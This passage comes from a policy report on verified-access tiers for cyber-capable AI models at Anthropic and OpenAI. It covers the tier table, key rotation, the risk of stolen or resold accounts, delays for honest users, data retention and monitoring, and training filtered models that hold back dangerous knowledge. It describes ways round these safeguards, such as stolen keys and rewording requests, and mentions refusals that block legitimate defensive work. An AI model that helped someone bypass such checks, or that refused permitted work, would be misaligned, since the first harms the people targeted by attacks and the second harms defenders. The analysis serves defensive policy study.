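| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations, description of the work |
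| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and why the second tier isn't enough |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and requests with stated malicious intent. In-house and government teams applying for the second tier must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This confirmation comes closer to establishing permission than a passport, which only identifies the applicant. But it is still the applicant's own statement, and Anthropic doesn't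 describe checking each target before the model acts.

Verification gives attackers a reason to steal or borrow a trusted account, or to work at a trusted company. Some of the account rules seem designed to counter this. Organisations in the first tier must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. These rules would have made it harder for the hacktivist to use stolen keys for a month, though a thief with continuing access to a company's systems could take each new key. Anthropic also requires separate approval before a firm can use its access to serve customers, and doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model directly. Without these restrictions, one verified company could resell its access to people nobody had checked.

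The main objection comes from honest users, who face delays that attackers using open-weight models avoid. Independent researchers can join only Anthropic's lowest tier, even if their work resembles that of a professional testing firm. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for that tier and two weeks for Red Team Access, but high demand has made reviews slower. Approved users may still run into refusals and blocks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

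Users also have to accept closer monitoring. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data. OpenAI angered some users of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, by announcing that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models even if users had opted out. Johnson reports that the company then clarified that users could still opt out of training, but that it would use their data to prevent abuse. That distinction matters a lot to security researchers, who may be working on flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

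Providers could also verify users before giving them access to dangerous knowledge, not only before lifting refusals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without such knowledge and connecting it to a specialised database only for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a related technique that produces two versions of a model, one with the sensitive capability and one without. Unverified users would then be unable to get the missing knowledge by rewording a request, though they could still find it elsewhere and supply it themselves. The provider would have to protect the database or the fuller model from theft, and would still need monitors for trusted users.
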